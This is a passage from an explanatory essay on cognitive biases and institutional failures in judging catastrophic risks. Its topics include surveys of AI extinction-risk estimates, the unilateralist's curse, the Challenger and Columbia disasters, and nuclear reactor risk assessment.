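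A detailed account of a disaster may therefore seem more likely than it should, and people may prepare for that one scenario when a broader defence would protect them better. Yudkowsky points out that detailed reassurance has the same effect. Suppose a technology is safe only if five independent conditions all hold, each with a 90% chance. The chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A plan that lists all five can sound safer than one that mentions only two, although it has more ways to fail.

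People also tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. In an experiment that Davies and Roy-Stang describe, people could bet either on drawing a red marble at least once in seven tries from a bag with 10% red marbles, or on drawing red all seven times from a bag with 90% red marbles. The first bet has a 52% chance of winning (1 − 0.9⁷), and the second has a 48% chance (0.9⁷). People consistently chose the second. The gap is only four percentage points, so the experiment is better evidence of the direction of the error than of its size.

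Many dangers have this structure. Davies and Roy-Stang apply it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that is more capable than the average human in nearly every field. If ten companies were each trying to build AGI and each had an independent 5% chance, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 40%. Someone who thinks about one company at a time could easily miss this. The total would be lower if all ten faced the same technical obstacle, because their chances would not be independent. People can also undervalue a set of safeguards by considering them one at a time. Three independent safeguards that each stop half of all accidents would together stop seven out of eight.

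### Too much confidence

People who estimate a risk usually think their estimate is more reliable than it is. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people to estimate unfamiliar quantities, such as the number of eggs produced in the United States in a year, and to give a range they were 98% sure contained each answer. The true value fell outside the range in 426 of 1,000 cases, compared with the 20 or so expected if people had judged their own knowledge correctly. When the researchers asked another group for "astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high" values, the true value fell outside them 38% of the time.

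Experts have done no better in some tests. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it gave way, and each gave a range they thought had a 50% chance of containing the true height. None did. If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors independent, the chance of all seven missing would have been less than 1%. In another study, physicians examined 1,531 patients with a cough and estimated each patient's chance of having pneumonia. For the patients they thought most likely to have it, their estimates averaged 88%, but fewer than 20% of those patients had it.

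People who feel almost certain are wrong far more often than their stated odds imply. In 1977, Baruch Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people which of two causes of death was more common and what the odds were that their answer was right. Answers given odds of 100 to 1 were correct 73% of the time, and those given odds of a million to one or more were correct 90% of the time.

The chance of such an error can be far larger than a very small risk estimate, as Ord argued about the first atomic test. An expert might put a risk at one in a million, when experts this sure are badly wrong one time in a hundred. If the risk in those cases is really 10%, the overall risk is about 0.1%, a thousand times the expert's figure. Yudkowsky makes an exception for numbers that come from good accident records or a well-tested model. For example, we can trust a calculation that a lottery ticket has a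 tiny chance of winning.

Overconfidence can exaggerate a danger as well. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, opens by contrasting the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. At least one of them must be far too sure, but the research on overconfidence cannot show which.

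### Losses too large to feel

In an experiment from the early 1990s, researchers told three groups of people about migrating birds that drowned in uncovered oil ponds. They gave each group a different number of deaths a year and asked its members how much they would pay for nets to cover the ponds.

| Birds saved each year | Average amount offered |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 |
| 20,000 | $78 |
| 200,000 | $88 |

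People offered 10% more when the number of birds was a hundred times larger. Psychologists call this scope neglect. Kahneman suggests that readers imagine one exhausted bird, its feathers soaked in oil, and that this image determines their offer. Others think that people pay for the satisfaction of doing good, or that they have a fixed amount in mind for "the environment" and offer that amount whatever the question. No group saw the other groups' numbers, so the experiment does not show that people would ignore the difference if they could compare the numbers.

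Studies involving human lives have found similar results. When researchers raised the stated risk from chlorinated drinking water by a factor of 600, the amount people would pay to remove it only quadrupled, from $3.78 to $15.23. In another study, multiplying the number of lives saved by ten had no effect.

In the last section's invented example, the disaster caused a loss of 10,000. If people felt that as a loss of only 1,000, they would go ahead at any risk below about 2.6%, when the correct limit is 0.27%. They would also wait and test at risks of up to 24%, when they should stop at 3.1%. Ord gives attitudes to nuclear war as a real example in *The Precipice* (2020). He argues that because people regard any nuclear war as an utter disaster, they fail to distinguish a war between countries with a handful of weapons from one between countries with thousands, which could kill a thousand times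 as many people.

Scope neglect applies to benefits too. A medicine that would save ten million people may attract little more enthusiasm than one that would save a hundred thousand, which would make people too cautious about the technology behind it. People can also rate a smaller benefit higher than a larger one. In a study by Slovic and colleagues, people rated their support for new airport safety equipment on a scale from 0 to 20. Equipment that would save 150 lives scored 10.4, but equipment that would save "98% of 150 lives" scored 13.6, probably because 98% sounds close to perfect.

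### Fear and liking

Technologies such as nuclear power and AI may have both large benefits and large risks. Many people find it hard to keep both in mind because they rely on a general feeling that a technology is good or bad, a habit called the affect heuristic. Melissa Finucane and colleagues (2000) gave people information about either the risks or the benefits of technologies such as nuclear power. People who learned that the benefits were high then judged the risks to be lower, although they had learned nothing about the risks. Learning that the risks were high likewise led people to judge the benefits to be lower. This inverse link between the two judgements became much stronger when people had to answer quickly.

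Lack of knowledge seems to have the same effect as lack of time. In a 2001 study, financial analysts who liked an unfamiliar share expected it to have high returns and low risk. For familiar shares, they expected higher returns to come with higher risk, as economic theory predicts. People usually know little about a new technology, so a good first impression may lead them to underrate its dangers, and a bad one to underrate its benefits.

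Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) summarises his studies in which people rated dozens of hazards on many qualities. Ratings for one group of qualities tended to rise and fall together, and he called this group dread. People dread hazards that they cannot control, that could kill many at once, and that harm people who get little benefit from them. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it, even if it killed few people in an average year.

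Dread can do harm. After the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove long distances to avoid flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more people died on the roads over the following year as a result. But Slovic did not regard dread simply as an error. People may reasonably care about consent, fairness and the danger of losing everyone at once, which a count of average yearly deaths leaves out. The danger of losing everyone at once is the main reason to worry about a global catastrophe.

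Sunstein, the critic of strong precaution, describes a related error he calls probability neglect. When an outcome is frightening enough, people focus on how bad it would be and hardly consider how likely it is. He relies partly on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001), who asked people what they would pay to avoid either a painful but harmless electric shock or the loss of $20.

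| Chance of the bad outcome | Price to avoid losing $20 | Price to avoid the shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 | $7 |
| 99% | $18 | $10 |

The amount people would pay to avoid losing money closely followed the probability of the loss. The amount they would pay to avoid the shock barely changed with its probability, so they would have paid far too much to remove a 1% chance of it. However, Many Labs 2, a large replication project, did not find the effect when it repeated another experiment from the same article, in which people chose between cash and a kiss from a film star. The evidence that strong feelings make people ignore probability is therefore too weak to support Sunstein's argument. He also thinks that people may treat a small risk as zero when it does not frighten them, which would lead to too little caution.

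### Which way do the errors point?

| Bias | Too much caution when | Too little caution when |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | News or films supply vivid examples | The disaster has never happened |
| Normalcy bias | Rarely | Warning signs conflict with experience |
| Conjunction fallacy | A detailed disaster story sounds likely | A detailed safety plan sounds reliable |
| Underestimated disjunctions | Any of several safeguards could prevent harm | Any of several failures could cause it |
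| Overconfidence | Forecasters are nearly sure of disaster | Forecasters are nearly sure of safety |
| Scope neglect | The benefits are very large | The losses are very large |
| Affect heuristic | People dislike the technology | People like the technology |
| Dread | The danger seems uncontrollable | The danger seems familiar |
| Probability neglect | An unlikely outcome is frightening | An unlikely outcome arouses no feeling |

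Several entries in this table are extrapolations from the experiments, especially where the experiment tested only one direction. No one can add up the two columns, because the errors vary in size from question to question. An engineer who likes her project and has never seen it fail may underrate a danger that a newspaper reader overrates.

### What experiments on AI have found

Davies and Roy-Stang propose two tests, neither of which they ran. In the first, they predict that people will think it more likely that a particular company will develop AGI this century than that anyone at all will. The second would show people headlines that put the risk of extinction from AI at 1 in 10 or at 1 in 10,000 and measure how their attitudes change.

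*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on how people respond to warnings about AI, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as biased decisions, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The headlines about catastrophe raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first experiment, and by 0.25 points in the third. On a 10-point scale the rise was 0.31, and it was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

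Warnings therefore made people think AI was more dangerous, as the availability heuristic would predict, but only slightly. People still thought present harms were more likely than a catastrophe, and Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that the warnings distracted them from those harms. The measure of capability was imperfect because a single question combined how likely AI was to cause a problem with how likely it was to "be capable of causing" it. Since nobody knows the true risk, the experiments cannot show whether the headlines made people's beliefs more or less accurate.

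Warning of extinction may be a poor way to get people's attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of different messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk came last in every demographic group. The proposed reasons are that people avoid thinking about death, misjudge how fast exponential growth is, and don't connect extinction with their own lives. The study did not test these explanations, and some people may instead have found the warnings unconvincing.

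The influence of fiction is harder to judge. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* reports interviews with experts who believed that popular culture had polarised opinion about AI. One said that the vivid stories in books on superintelligence make that danger easy to talk about, but that this does not make it the greatest risk. These are informed opinions, and nobody in the study measured how a film or book affected anyone's estimate of risk.

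The way researchers ask the question has the largest known effect. In an experiment on anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people. They then asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries was above or below the number on the wheel, and what the percentage was. The median answer was 25% among people who saw 15 and 45% among people who saw 65, even though both groups knew that the wheel had nothing to do with the answer.

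A survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies predictions, found a similar effect on a much larger scale. The institute asked 912 college graduates to estimate, as a percentage, the chance of human extinction by 2100. It then showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, from a coin toss (1 in 2) to a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and asked them to give their estimate as "1 in X".

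| Danger by 2100 | Median answer as a percentage | Median answer as "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The second method lowered the estimate for AI by a factor of 600,000. In the last section's invented example, waiting is the better choice if the risk is 2%, and going ahead at once is better if it is 1 in 30 million, so the way the question was asked would have changed the decision. The survey does not show which answer was better. Percentages may draw people towards numbers between 1 and 99, and a list with several tiny probabilities may draw them towards tiny ones. The survey changed the format and the examples together, so it cannot separate their effects. Experts who have thought about the question for years may be less easily swayed, but the survey did not test them.

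Experts' estimates may also depend on how the questions are worded. In a survey by AI Impacts, a research group, half of the AI researchers gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part because he thought many of the questions took the existential risk for granted. His objection is plausible, but he did not measure how much different wording would have changed the answers.

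Estimates of risk also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at a Harvard talk on whether AI could end humanity, and warns that the title probably attracted people who were already worried. It also notes that AI researchers may be biased in both directions. Understanding the technical difficulties could raise their estimates, but people who thought the work dangerous may have chosen other careers, which would lower the average among those who remain. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which drew on 272 specialists in AI risk, cautions that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more concerned than other experts, and that specialists may be less well calibrated than practised forecasters.

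*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the experts who knew least about AI safety research were the least worried about a catastrophe. Their lack of knowledge might explain their lack of worry, but it is equally possible that people who already worry about a catastrophe are more likely to read about AI safety than people who find one implausible.

### When simple rules work well

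Gigerenzer has long argued that psychologists are too quick to call people irrational. He points out that "probable" can mean "plausible" in ordinary speech, and it is plausible that Linda is a feminist. Far fewer people commit the conjunction fallacy when experimenters ask how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are feminist bank tellers. But most students also chose badly in the bet on the coloured die, which didn't use the word "probable", so wording explains only part of the fallacy. Still, Gigerenzer is right that the form of a question can create much of an apparent bias, as it did in the survey on extinction.

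His broader point is that a simple rule can beat a sophisticated calculation when nobody knows the probabilities. Statisticians divide the average squared error of a prediction into parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias here means that a method's estimates are off in the same direction on average, and variance means that they change a lot from one sample of data to another. A complicated method can fit past data closely and so have little bias, but when data are scarce it also fits chance patterns that will not recur, so its variance is high. A simple rule ignores most of the data, which gives it more bias but less variance, and its total error can be smaller.

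Gigerenzer's favourite example is an investor who divides money equally among all the available funds. In 2009 Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared this rule with 14 more sophisticated methods on seven sets of financial data and found that none of the 14 was consistently better. An investor who ignores the statistics on past returns looks biased by textbook standards but may do just as well.

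This is a good reason to distrust elaborate models of unprecedented risks, which contain many numbers that nobody can estimate well, but a weaker reason to trust intuition about those risks. Researchers could check the equal split against decades of market prices, and they know where it does well. No one can check a rule of thumb about human extinction that way. Judging frequency by memory works when a person's memories are a fair sample of what happens, but there is no sample for an event that has never happened.

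### Using bias as an argument

Each side in the debate over AI accuses the other of bias. *Big bang, low bar* quotes an editorial in *Nature* that dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks", and a *Washington Post* article in which critics said that the claims of those who fear AI "sound closer to a religion than research". *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, by contrast, compares scepticism about AI safety to the scepticism about climate science that delayed action on global warming. Sceptics can argue that films have made people too fearful of AI, while those who fear it can argue that people are too calm because an AI catastrophe has no precedent.

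Even correctly showing that a belief comes from a bias only removes one piece of evidence for it, and provides no evidence that the belief is false. Suppose that 30% of people would fear a technology if it were safe and 90% would fear it if it were dangerous. Learning that someone is afraid then triples the odds that the technology is dangerous. But if films have frightened people so much that 90% would be afraid in either case, learning that someone is afraid neither raises nor lowers the odds.

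Knowing about biases can even make people worse at judging evidence. Charles Taber and Milton Lodge gave students arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action. Students spent more effort attacking the arguments they disagreed with, especially those who knew the most about politics, because they had more knowledge to argue with. Yudkowsky warns that people can misuse a list of biases in the same way if they search for errors only in conclusions they dislike.

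He advises looking for an opponent's factual mistake first. If there is none, the opponent's psychology is irrelevant. For example, anyone who wants to know the yearly chance of an asteroid strike has to study astronomy and the record of past impacts, even though a critic may be right that a novel about a strike is alarmist.

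## What goes wrong when groups, companies and governments decide?

The last section covered errors in individual judgment. But even people who judge carefully can make a reckless or timid decision together, because the outcome also depends on who can act alone, who gains or loses by acting, and what the people in charge hear.

### When anyone can act alone

A harmful act tends to occur when any one of several independent actors can carry it out, because only one needs to misjudge it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their example, twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing particles into the upper atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but the most optimistic one thinks the benefits outweigh the risks and goes ahead, deciding for everyone.

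Suppose an act is harmful and each of n actors has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it to be good. If they judge independently, the chance that they all refrain is 0.9ⁿ, so the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

| Number of actors | Harmful act occurs if any one can act | Harmful act occurs if a majority must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% |
| 20 | 88% | Below 0.001% |

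To keep the risk at 10% with twenty actors, each of them would have to be wrong only about 0.5% of the time.

In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each actor estimates the value of the act and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. The estimates contain random errors, which are as likely to be too low as too high. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a single actor goes ahead 16% of the time, but at least one of five goes ahead 58% of the time. The average estimate is about right, but whether anyone acts depends on the highest estimate, which tends to be further above the truth in larger groups. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overrates the prize tends to win it.

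The curse can arise without cognitive bias or distorted incentives, since everyone in this model wants what is best for all and nobody's judgement leans in either direction. But the actors' errors must be at least partly independent. If all twenty relied on the same flawed report, they would be right or wrong together, so the risk would stay at 10% and a majority vote wouldn't reduce it.

In 1859 many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one person to do it. Thomas Austin, a landowner, wanted some hunting and "a touch of home", and the rabbits he brought multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Other cases are harder to judge. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all of them kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it because they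 believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether they were wrong.

### Lifting the curse, and the price of doing so

The actors could begin by sharing their evidence and reasoning, but this may not produce agreement. It also does not help when the dispute is about whether to release information.

Alternatively, each actor could ask what the act would be worth if everyone else had judged it harmful, and require a larger apparent benefit before going ahead. In one version of the model, a lone actor should act on any estimate above zero, while each of four actors should act only on an estimate above 1, which is one standard deviation higher. Actors can do this without communicating, but they need a rough idea of how many others could act.

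The remaining option is to leave the decision to the group, by following existing laws, holding a majority vote, or imagining how such a vote would go. Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even letting only the tallest person decide would remove the unilateralist's curse, though it wouldn't protect against that person's mistakes. A majority vote gives some protection against individual mistakes, but it raises the question of who should vote. Countries that thought a technology too dangerous may never have built it, so a vote among those that can use it would be biased towards using it. The people affected by the technology might have no vote.

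The curse can also make groups too timid. If everyone has to agree, one mistaken pessimist can block a good proposal. For example, any of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution. If each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a good resolution to be harmful, they would block it 41% of the time, though many real vetoes serve national interests instead. A veto can still be worthwhile when a disaster would be much worse than a delay. Suppose five inspectors must all approve a rocket launch, and each has an independent 10% chance of missing a fatal fault. They would all miss it in only one of every 100,000 faulty launches. If each also had an independent 10% chance of raising a false alarm, they would stop 41% of safe launches.

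One objection to deferring to the majority is that it suppresses useful dissent. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was, although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the dissenters who were right and forget those who did harm, and that a wider electorate might have supported Ellsberg. They also suggest that unilateral action may have done good in the past by offsetting excessive respect for authority, which is weaker in science today.

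These replies are plausible, but there is no count of good and bad unilateral acts to test them against. The slogan also works better for some acts than for others. A scientist who opposes a ban on releasing an organism can obey it and still argue against it, but a whistleblower cannot make the case to the public without revealing the secret and so breaking the rule.

### How a fault became normal

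Dissent is most valuable when the group is wrong. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings were supposed to stop hot gas from escaping between the segments of its booster rockets. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). Managers at the company, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the shuttle launched at 36°F (2°C).

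The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the case because she thought NASA's managers had knowingly broken the rules, but records in the National Archives convinced her that they had followed NASA's procedures. She called the problem the "normalisation of deviance", in which an organisation gradually accepts a departure from its standards because nothing terrible has followed.

Hot gas had damaged O-rings on earlier flights, and the engineers had investigated. Vaughan explains in *System Effects* that a flight with damage was often followed by one with less or none, which persuaded the engineers that they had understood and fixed the problem. When the damage kept returning, it began to look like normal operation. Each decision to fly became part of the basis for the next. According to Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, NASA waived its requirements for the O-rings instead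 of stopping flights to redesign the joint.

The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster, but that record was compatible with a high risk. At a constant risk of nearly 12% per flight, there would still be a 5% chance of 24 safe flights in a row. The damaged seals were also a warning that the joint did not work as its designers had intended. A safe return showed that the seals could survive that amount of damage under the conditions of that flight, which was weak evidence about a launch in the cold.

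NASA stopped flights for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine. But it depended on Congress for money and had a launch schedule to keep, so it would not stop to fully study a fault that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. The people who might have intervened knew about the damage but had to rely on the project engineers' account of how serious it was. A four-stage review before each launch mostly confirmed what the engineers had already accepted. NASA's own safety staff could not run independent tests, and an outside safety panel visited only occasionally.

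A presidential commission investigated the Challenger accident and largely blamed poor decisions by individual managers. NASA transferred the managers or let them retire early, and it improved its procedures. The commission had also called for an independent safety office with direct authority over all safety staff. NASA created the office but didn't give it that authority, and the programmes still paid the local safety staff who were supposed to check them. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth, killing another seven people. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. Foam had hit shuttles for years without causing a disaster.

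The board that investigated Columbia found nearly the same organisational causes as Vaughan found for Challenger. However, Vaughan worked on the board's staff, so its report is not fully independent support for her theory. Two disasters also cannot show how often organisations have similar faults without coming to harm.

### Races and other people's jobs

NASA's managers misjudged the risk and were also under pressure to launch. One way to tell a cognitive bias from a distorted incentive is to ask whether people would choose differently if they knew the true odds. If so, better judgement could help, but training people to estimate risks cannot solve the problem if they would still make the harmful choice because it benefits them.

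In a hypothetical race, two firms compete for a profit of 100. Each can run a safety test or skip it to save time. If only one firm skips the test, it wins, and if both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. Each skipped test adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would cost society 10,000, of which each firm would bear 100. The table shows what one firm can expect to earn.

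| | The other firm tests | The other firm skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| This firm tests | 50 | −1 |
| This firm skips the test | 99 | 48 |

Each firm expects to earn more by skipping the test, whatever the other does. So both skip it and expect to earn 48 each, although they could have earned 50 each if both had tested. Society's expected loss from disaster is 200, twice the profit at stake. Both firms know the odds exactly, and both would gain from a rule that made them test, as long as it applied to them equally.

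Misjudgement can start a race too. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, and he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he came to think that the Germans were probably working on a bomb, and he confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this set off Britain's bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, and left the Manhattan Project. Accurate information about a rival can prevent this kind of mistake, but it may speed up a race if the rival is close behind.

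Responsibility can also become so widely shared that nobody acts on it. Suppose several engineers notice the same danger. Reporting it would cost an engineer 1, perhaps in lost time or a manager's goodwill, and if nobody reports it, each will lose 10. Everyone would like someone else to speak up. If they all reason alike, each stays silent with a probability q at which the two choices are equally costly:

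1 = 10 × qⁿ⁻¹.

With two engineers, q is 0.1, and the chance that both stay silent is 1%. The chance that all stay silent rises to about 6% with five engineers and about 9% with twenty. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. In this model, larger groups are less likely to take a precaution that burdens whoever acts, while the unilateralist's curse makes them more likely to take a harmful step.

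### Votes for relief, blame for approval

Preparing for disasters seems to win elected politicians very few votes. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal spending on natural disasters in US counties with how those counties voted in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. Spending on preparation, such as flood protection and emergency planning, had no measurable effect on the vote.

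Yet preparation saved far more than it cost. By their estimate, a 1% increase in preparedness spending over two presidential terms cost about $6.7 million and prevented about $49 million of damage in the next term, which is roughly $7 for every dollar spent. Counting later years brings the saving to about $15 per dollar. The $15 figure is an average, and an extra dollar would probably save less because governments tend to fund the most urgent projects first. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government nevertheless spent about $3 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparation.

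Healy and Malhotra concluded that voters are short-sighted. However, relief won votes only when it was paid directly to individuals, not when it helped whole communities, such as by clearing debris. Almost no preparedness money went to individuals, so the data can't show whether voters would have rewarded that kind of preparedness spending.

More recent research suggests that voters do want prevention. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports a survey of 2,932 Americans in which 69% said the government should put prevention before relief and 20% said the opposite. Respondents also considered hypothetical governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending more on prevention increased support for a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. Between 1990 and 2022, voters approved 9 of 11 state referendums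 on disaster preparedness (82%), slightly more than the usual share for referendums of that kind.

Both findings could be right. The survey told people about each governor's spending, but real voters see relief on the news and seldom hear about preparations. So politicians have little incentive to prepare, even if voters would approve. Gilens and colleagues also cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief. Better information could correct the legislators' belief, and publicity about preparations could help voters reward prevention. It may be harder to win votes by preventing a catastrophe that has never happened, but neither study tested that.

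Regulators can have the opposite incentive, since people blame them for accidents but rarely notice the lives lost to a delay. Suppose a regulator can only approve or stop the invented technology from section 2, which has a benefit of 100 if safe and a loss of 10,000 in a disaster. Society should stop it if the risk of disaster is above about 1%. But a regulator who gets all the blame for a disaster and only a tenth of the credit for the benefit has an incentive to stop it if the risk is above about 0.1%.

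This is a reason to expect too much caution, but it does not show that any particular agency is too cautious. Officials may also face pressure from companies, patients or ministers to approve products quickly. The same government can face both incentives, so it may be slow to approve a useful medicine and also neglect to prepare for a pandemic.

### What policymakers and scientists say

Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, interviewed 16 people who worked on policy for AI or biotechnology. They included civil servants from the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, as well as people from companies and civil society. Many thought governments were badly prepared for a global catastrophe and would improve only after a disaster. In late 2019, one senior adviser feared the world would take pandemic preparation seriously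 only once it was too late.

Several interviewees blamed incentives. An official with experience of international bodies said that staff at the World Bank and the World Health Organization had little incentive to look at risk, and instead responded to instructions from member states, the daily news and competition with other agencies for money. The director of a non-governmental organisation warned that rules in one country might drive companies to another. But a former government researcher thought lawmakers were mostly too busy, "like single parents with three jobs".

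Nathan and Hyams distinguish risks that governments neglect almost by accident from those they neglect because of elections or economic and military competition. Accidental neglect is easier to fix. One interviewee persuaded a congressional aide to change a few words in a directive, which secured a significant sum for research on the ethics of one such risk. The interviewee said the member of Congress neither understood nor cared about the issue.

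For a second study, *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*, Nathan and Hyams (2022) interviewed 15 researchers, about half in AI and half in biotechnology. Four-fifths worked in the United States and the rest in the European Union. Many were far more interested in understanding and building things than in policy, which one senior AI researcher found "boring and distressing". Another said computer scientists knew someone would have to create laws and institutions to control AI, but thought "it's somebody else's job".

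Some researchers did worry about governance, but often in a field next to their own. One who knew the safety rules for making DNA was amazed that protein design had no equivalent. Nathan and Hyams connect this to the Collingridge dilemma, since the people best able to steer a technology early on may be the least interested in doing so. Money also mattered. One interviewee described technical experts who took an interest in policy in Washington, then returned to better-paid research in California.

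Interviews like these can reveal motives and obstacles that official documents leave out. But Nathan and Hyams found their interviewees largely through personal contacts and recommendations, and 31 people are too few to show how common a view is among policymakers or scientists. The studies also did not observe any decisions, so they cannot show how much the incentives people described affected what they did. People may misunderstand their own motives too, and one biologist joked that he understood other people's minds better than his own.

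The scientists often described their colleagues as indifferent to governance and themselves as exceptions. Nathan and Hyams suggest this may be because scientists care more about governance than they admit to one another, or because the few who do care were the ones willing to talk.

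## Has nuclear power been judged too safe or too dangerous?

Nuclear power is one of the few dangerous technologies for which we can compare early risk estimates with what happened later. People have judged it both too safe and too dangerous. Engineers trusted their calculations too much and overlooked ways a plant could fail. Governments that closed working reactors for fear of an accident probably caused more deaths than they prevented, because people burned more coal or paid more to heat their homes.

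### How engineers estimate the risk of a meltdown

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. Operators can stop the splitting within seconds, but the fragments are radioactive and keep giving off heat as they decay. Unless something carries this heat away, the fuel melts and radioactive material may escape. Much of reactor safety therefore consists of keeping the fuel cool after a shutdown.

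Counting meltdowns gives a poor estimate of their frequency because they are so rare. In a probabilistic risk assessment, analysts instead combine the probabilities of smaller failures, which happen often enough to measure. They draw an event tree, which starts with one thing going wrong and branches according to whether each safety system works.

Suppose a reactor loses power from the grid once every 20 years on average, or 0.05 times a year. Two diesel generators should then start, and either can run the cooling system. If both fail, a steam-driven pump can cool the fuel without electricity. Each generator fails to start 2% of the time, and the pump fails 10% of the time. Analysts calculate the probability that both generators fail using a fault tree, which works backwards from a system's failure to the faults that would cause it. If the two failures are independent, the probability is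 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.0004.

| What happens after the grid fails | Calculation | Times per year |
|---|---|---|
| At least one generator starts | 0.05 × 0.9996 | 0.04998 |
| Both generators fail but the pump works | 0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.9 | 0.000018 |
| Both generators and the pump fail, and the fuel melts | 0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.1 | 0.000002 |

By this calculation, a power cut would melt the fuel about once in 500,000 years. Analysts do the same for burst pipes and every other starting event they can think of, then add up the results. They can also extend the tree to cover whether the building around the reactor would contain the radioactive material, which way the wind would blow and how many people live nearby.

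Because the calculation multiplies several numbers, their errors multiply too. If the true figures for the grid, each generator and the pump were all twice as high, meltdowns would be 16 times as frequent. Wrongly treating failures as independent can cause an even larger error, because one event can disable several systems at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If one generator failure in 20 has a cause that stops both generators, such as dirty fuel, the estimate rises to once in about 150,000 years. If a flood also cuts off the grid and ruins both generators and the pump once in 1,000 years, the fuel would melt about 500 times as often as in the first estimate. Better data on generators and pumps would not reveal this problem.

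### The estimate of 1975

The US Atomic Energy Commission began the first full study of this kind in 1972. According to the American Nuclear Society, Stephen Hanauer, one of the commission's safety experts, had wondered beforehand, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed a team of 60 people for three years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over reactor regulation in January 1975, published their results as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975).

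Rasmussen's team estimated that a reactor's core would melt once in 20,000 years of operation. With 100 reactors running, the chance of a meltdown somewhere in the United States would be about 1 in 200 each year. The team thought the most likely kind of meltdown would kill nobody. To estimate the harm from worse accidents, they considered 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and population. They estimated a 1 in a million chance each year that an accident at one of the 100 reactors would quickly kill 1,000 or more people, the same chance as for a meteorite.

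They thought their probabilities might be too high or too low by a factor of about five. They also admitted that there was "no way of proving" they had considered every possible accident, but thought they were unlikely to have missed one that would significantly change the overall risk.

The new commission publicly praised the study. Critics objected, some of them in Congress, and in 1977 the commission set up a review under the physicist Harold Lewis. The commission's chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), later sent Congress a summary of the findings. The reviewers could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but believed that it "greatly understated" the error bounds. They found some of the data inadequate and some of the statistical methods questionable, and noted that Rasmussen's team had been unable to quantify common-cause failures. They also thought that the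 study's summary made reactors look safer, compared with other risks, than the study justified.

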